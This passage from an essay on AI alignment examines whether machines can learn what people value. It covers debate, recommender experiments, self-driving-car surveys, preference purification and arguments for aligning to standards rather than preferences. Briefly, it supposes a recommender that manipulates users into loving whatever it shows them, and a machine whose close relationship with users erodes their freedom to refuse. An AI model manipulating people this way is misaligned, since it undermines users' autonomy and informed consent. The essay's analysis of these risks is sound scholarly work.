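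Debate could also make the verdicts worse. A judge who likes hearing their prejudices confirmed would reward the debater who confirmed them, although a judge who willingly corrects a bias once they see it should reach better verdicts. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some level of ability and harms those below it. They call this an intuition and propose testing it in experiments where people play the AI systems. Extra time may not be enough to improve a judgement, since Suter and Hertwig's students gave the same answers after three minutes of distraction as after three minutes of thought.

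### What people would ideally read

People can distinguish between what they want and what they would like to want, and a program can learn the difference. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) showed 898 people 52 posts about news articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They trained programs to predict both answers from how inclined the person was to read other articles now or save them for later.

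In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to 42 of the articles. A program then recommended one of the remaining ten, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. All ratings are on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
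| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal-preference program was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other program was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. A company that judged by clicks would choose the scandal, even though its users said they would be slightly more likely to return for the finance tips.

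The experiment gives some support to the weak form of the assumption. The program used new users' reactions to other articles to predict what they would ideally read, without asking them about their ideals. It could do this because 898 other people had already said which of their preferences they endorsed. Their answers provided the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour alone can't supply.

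The experiment is weaker evidence that anyone was better off. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions will probably say that doing so was worthwhile, even if they soon forget what they read. Khambatta and colleagues asked for ratings straight after the article and did not check whether anyone's finances improved. They also made everyone read the recommended article, so that the comparison included people who had not chosen it. The pattern was similar whether or not people had chosen the article, but outside an experiment, most people offered the finance tips would not have read them.

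### Cars that people praise but would not buy

People's answers to different questions can also conflict. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys in the United States about self-driving cars. In the first, 76% of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one pedestrian, so people were weighing the number of lives saved and not just endorsing self-sacrifice.

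Their answers about buying a car were very different. The table gives the median likelihood of buying, on a scale up to 100, from two of the later surveys.

| Car on offer | Likelihood of buying |
|---|---|
| Protects its passengers, even if 10 or 20 pedestrians die | 50 |
| Minimises deaths, even if the buyer and a relative die | 19 |
| Not subject to government rules on whom to sacrifice | 59 |
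| Required by the government to minimise deaths | 21 |

Both kinds of answer could be sincere. Suppose a town has 1,000 drivers, and each car that minimises deaths reduces its owner's safety by one unit but provides five units of safety, shared equally among all the drivers. A driver who buys such a car alone loses 1 and gains 0.005. If everyone buys one, each driver loses 1 and gains 5. Every driver could therefore want the whole town to have these cars and still buy the other kind. An observer with only the sales records would correctly predict what drivers buy, but a machine that used those records to design the town's traffic would give the drivers the outcome they like less.

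This can't be the whole explanation, because a government rule would solve the drivers' problem, and most participants disapproved of one. Even when the rule would save ten pedestrians and the participant was the only passenger, average support was between 36 and 48 out of 100. Some people may distrust governments, or may admire the sacrifice but think nobody should force it on them. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these are early opinions on a new public issue and may change.

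The surveys compare what people said with other things they said, since nobody bought a car. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys because the answers might not reflect the real situation. Sales records would show which cars people bought, but not whether the buyers thought everyone should have the same kind.

### What an answer can hide

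Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it. Bonnefon and colleagues, for example, paid participants 25 cents whichever car they praised. A purchase is better evidence of commitment because the buyer gives something up. But the price also affects what people buy. A parent who buys an old car without airbags may value their children's safety as much as anyone, but have no money for a better car.

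People may also answer in ways that make them look good. It is more flattering to say that one would ideally read about pensions than to admit an interest in the paternity scandal. Anonymity doesn't remove this motive, because people also care what they think of themselves. An observer who took every stated ideal at face value might recommend worthy articles that people wouldn't enjoy.

Small differences in how researchers ask a question can greatly change the answers. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a 1990 experiment in which researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Students in both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those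 choosing and $7.12 for those selling. Being told that the mug is already yours is hardly a good reason to value it twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

The time of day can also affect what people choose. In a workplace experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, people chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. A designer who treats the choice made after lunch as the considered one may be wrong, because a person who has just eaten may underestimate how much they will want the Mars bar.

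### Whether there is a considered judgement to find

Considered judgement is supposed to settle such cases. Irving and Askell suggest defining alignment by the answer a person would give with help avoiding their biases, all the knowledge in the world, and unlimited time to think. They call this reflective equilibrium, a philosophical term for a state in which a person's principles agree with their judgements about particular cases.

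A participant in the car surveys might hold that cars should minimise deaths but refuse to put their own child in one that does. They could make their views consistent by giving up the principle, perhaps deciding that parents may put their own children first, or by keeping it and accepting the car. Two people with the same starting views could therefore reach different equilibria, and which one a person reaches might depend on which argument they heard first.

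Irving and Askell accept that people would still disagree at reflective equilibrium, and that this equilibrium may not be well defined for real humans. They propose that a machine should recognise such disagreements and either choose an action that is reasonable on every view or wait while people deliberate further. Waiting works for many decisions, but they acknowledge that a driver whose brakes have failed cannot wait.

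Robert Sugden, an economist at the University of East Anglia, has a more basic objection, which is to a method called preference purification. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that this assumes an inner rational agent, a self with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Economists who use the method take the agent's rationality for granted, even though they describe the shell's psychology in detail.

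The Allais paradox shows why this matters. Imagine 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn at random.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in both gambles of each pair, and without them the two choices are identical, so expected utility theory requires people to prefer either 1 and 3 or 2 and 4. The theory doesn't determine which, so a purifier who removes the inconsistency has to decide what the person really wanted. Someone who values certainty for its own sake may deny having made a mistake.

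The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for the same electricity has probably made a mistake, because the prices can be ranked objectively. The drivers who hit five people beside an empty lane and the people who chose the worse bowl of jellybeans are similar cases. But there is no objective ranking of a Mars bar and an apple, or of the options in many of the moral choices that a machine would have to learn about.

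Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that they can avoid one by appealing to structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) rather than procedural rationality (how the person reasons). On this view, purified preferences describe a standard for the person's attitudes rather than something already in their head. This answers the psychological objection, but the Allais gambles show that there can be more than one way to make preferences consistent.

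### Separating preferences from mistakes

One of the two main ways economists have tried to make the correction is to reconstruct consistent preferences from inconsistent behaviour. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, places Beshears and colleagues (2008) among those who take this approach. Bleichrodt and colleagues (2001), for example, fitted a model in which people overreact to losses and misjudge probabilities, then removed both effects and treated what was left as the person's preferences. IRL researchers do much the same when they add a bias to the behavioural model and keep only the reward. Like the model of drivers at a yellow light, this method can discard caution that a person would defend.

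Bernheim and Rangel (2007, 2009) wanted to assume less. As Thoma explains, their method discards a choice only when there is clear evidence of a mistake. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might turn down a mince pie because they don't know it contains no meat. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a cafeteria customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, everything else there counts as better for them. If they take chocolate or a banana depending on which is at the front, the method doesn't rank the two.

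A machine could use this method to avoid claiming more than the evidence supports. It would never bring the customer liquorice, and it would ask before choosing between chocolate and a banana. But the method doesn't allow for slips. In the virtual-reality driving experiment, hurried people hit a lone obstacle 12% of the time, even though the lane beside it was empty. At that rate, someone who faced the same choice 20 times would have a 92% chance of slipping at least once, and the method would then give no ranking between hitting the obstacle and missing it. To prevent this, the designer would have to identify the slips first, which again requires judging what counts as a mistake.

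Sugden rejects this method along with the others, and Thoma responds with a dilemma for anyone who relies on hidden preferences. If these preferences are real mental states, everyone who makes inconsistent choices must be acting against their better judgement, which is implausible for the Allais gambles. If they are what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what the person wants now. For example, someone who already knew everything would have no desire to read, but that is no reason for other people to stop reading.

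Thoma proposes starting from what the person cares about now, such as taste or health, and allowing that these concerns may not completely rank the options. Thoma argues that Bernheim and Rangel's method is compatible with this and therefore survives Sugden's criticism. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) also answers Sugden's criticisms and identifies limitations in Sugden's alternative.

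Sugden proposes judging an arrangement by the opportunities it offers instead of by inferred preferences. By this standard, someone who can choose fresh coffee, instant coffee or tea is better off than someone who can choose only between the two coffees. A machine could follow this rule without knowing which drink its owner prefers. But as Thoma points out, the rule can't rank two menus unless one contains everything on the other, so it wouldn't help a machine decide whether to offer coffee and tea or juice and water.

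### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect method for finding people's preferences might not show what they value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty or health. A preference shows only which option a person favours, not why. For example, two people might both choose fresh coffee, one for the taste and the other because a friend grows the beans. If the friend sells the farm, their choices may diverge, and a machine that had learned only their preferences couldn't predict this.

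Some values may have no common scale. The same paper gives the example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a prosperous one with no political freedom. Someone may be unable to say that either is better. A reward function can represent this only as a tie. But if the two countries were tied, an extra $100 in one of them would make it the better choice, and for most people it wouldn't.

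One repair is to keep a separate score for each value. *The Specification Trap* argues that the machine still has to choose one action. To do that, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes millions of decisions. But people also face these choices, such as whether to emigrate, and manage to make them. A machine that leaves the hardest choices to the person concerned doesn't need a complete scale for comparing values, as long as such choices are fairly rare.

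Preferences also change, sometimes because of the machine. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods, that interaction helps to form them, and that it is unclear which level should have authority. A recommender that persuaded its users to love whatever it showed them would satisfy their preferences perfectly. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites, made the related point that people adapt their preferences to what is available. Someone who grew up with no chance of going to university may sincerely say that they never wanted to, so neither a survey nor their behaviour would reveal what they had missed.

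*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore proposes that a machine should meet the standards of its role. A good general assistant, for example, admits uncertainty about what someone wants, respects their values as these change, and refuses requests to harm other people. The paper argues that RLHF already works partly this way. Raters usually judge which answer is more truthful or follows the instructions better, not which one they would personally enjoy. Their ratings are evidence about a standard, so the method can stay much the same even if its target changes from preferences to standards.

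The paper still accepts that a single inferred reward can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a journey, where people readily trade cost against quality. Defenders of preferences can reply that the standards have to come from somewhere. The paper says the people affected should negotiate them, but someone would still need to find out what those people think and decide what to do when they disagree.

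*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects combined human preferences as the target, because even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. It argues that AI should be accurate rather than flattering, since that is what people want when they reflect on the AI they would like to encounter. This again makes considered judgement the standard, though it would take a survey to show that people agree on it. Most developers still work from preferences, which *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes as the dominant technical approach.

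*The Specification Trap* objects to treating people's answers as final more than to asking for them. In its example, a machine learns to get consent before it acts, at a time when consent means explicit approval. It later becomes close to its users, who explicitly approve things they would otherwise have refused. The machine is still following its rule, but the users' trust may have compromised their freedom to refuse, which nobody considered when teaching it the rule. Any fixed record of values could become outdated in this way, whether it came from behaviour, ratings or a written list of principles.

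Developers can survey people again, and the paper agrees that regular updating is the right direction, but objects that each update only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. This objection seems too harsh, since laws are also fixed between amendments and can still work well if legislators revise them quickly enough. The paper accepts fixed targets for limited tools that people monitor. Its main concern is autonomous systems that change the world faster than anyone can revise their instructions. For those, it favours machines whose values and underlying concepts keep developing through interaction with people, but it leaves open whether anyone can build them. A machine that could revise its concept of consent might come to understand consent better or might learn to settle for less of it, and people would still have to judge which had happened.
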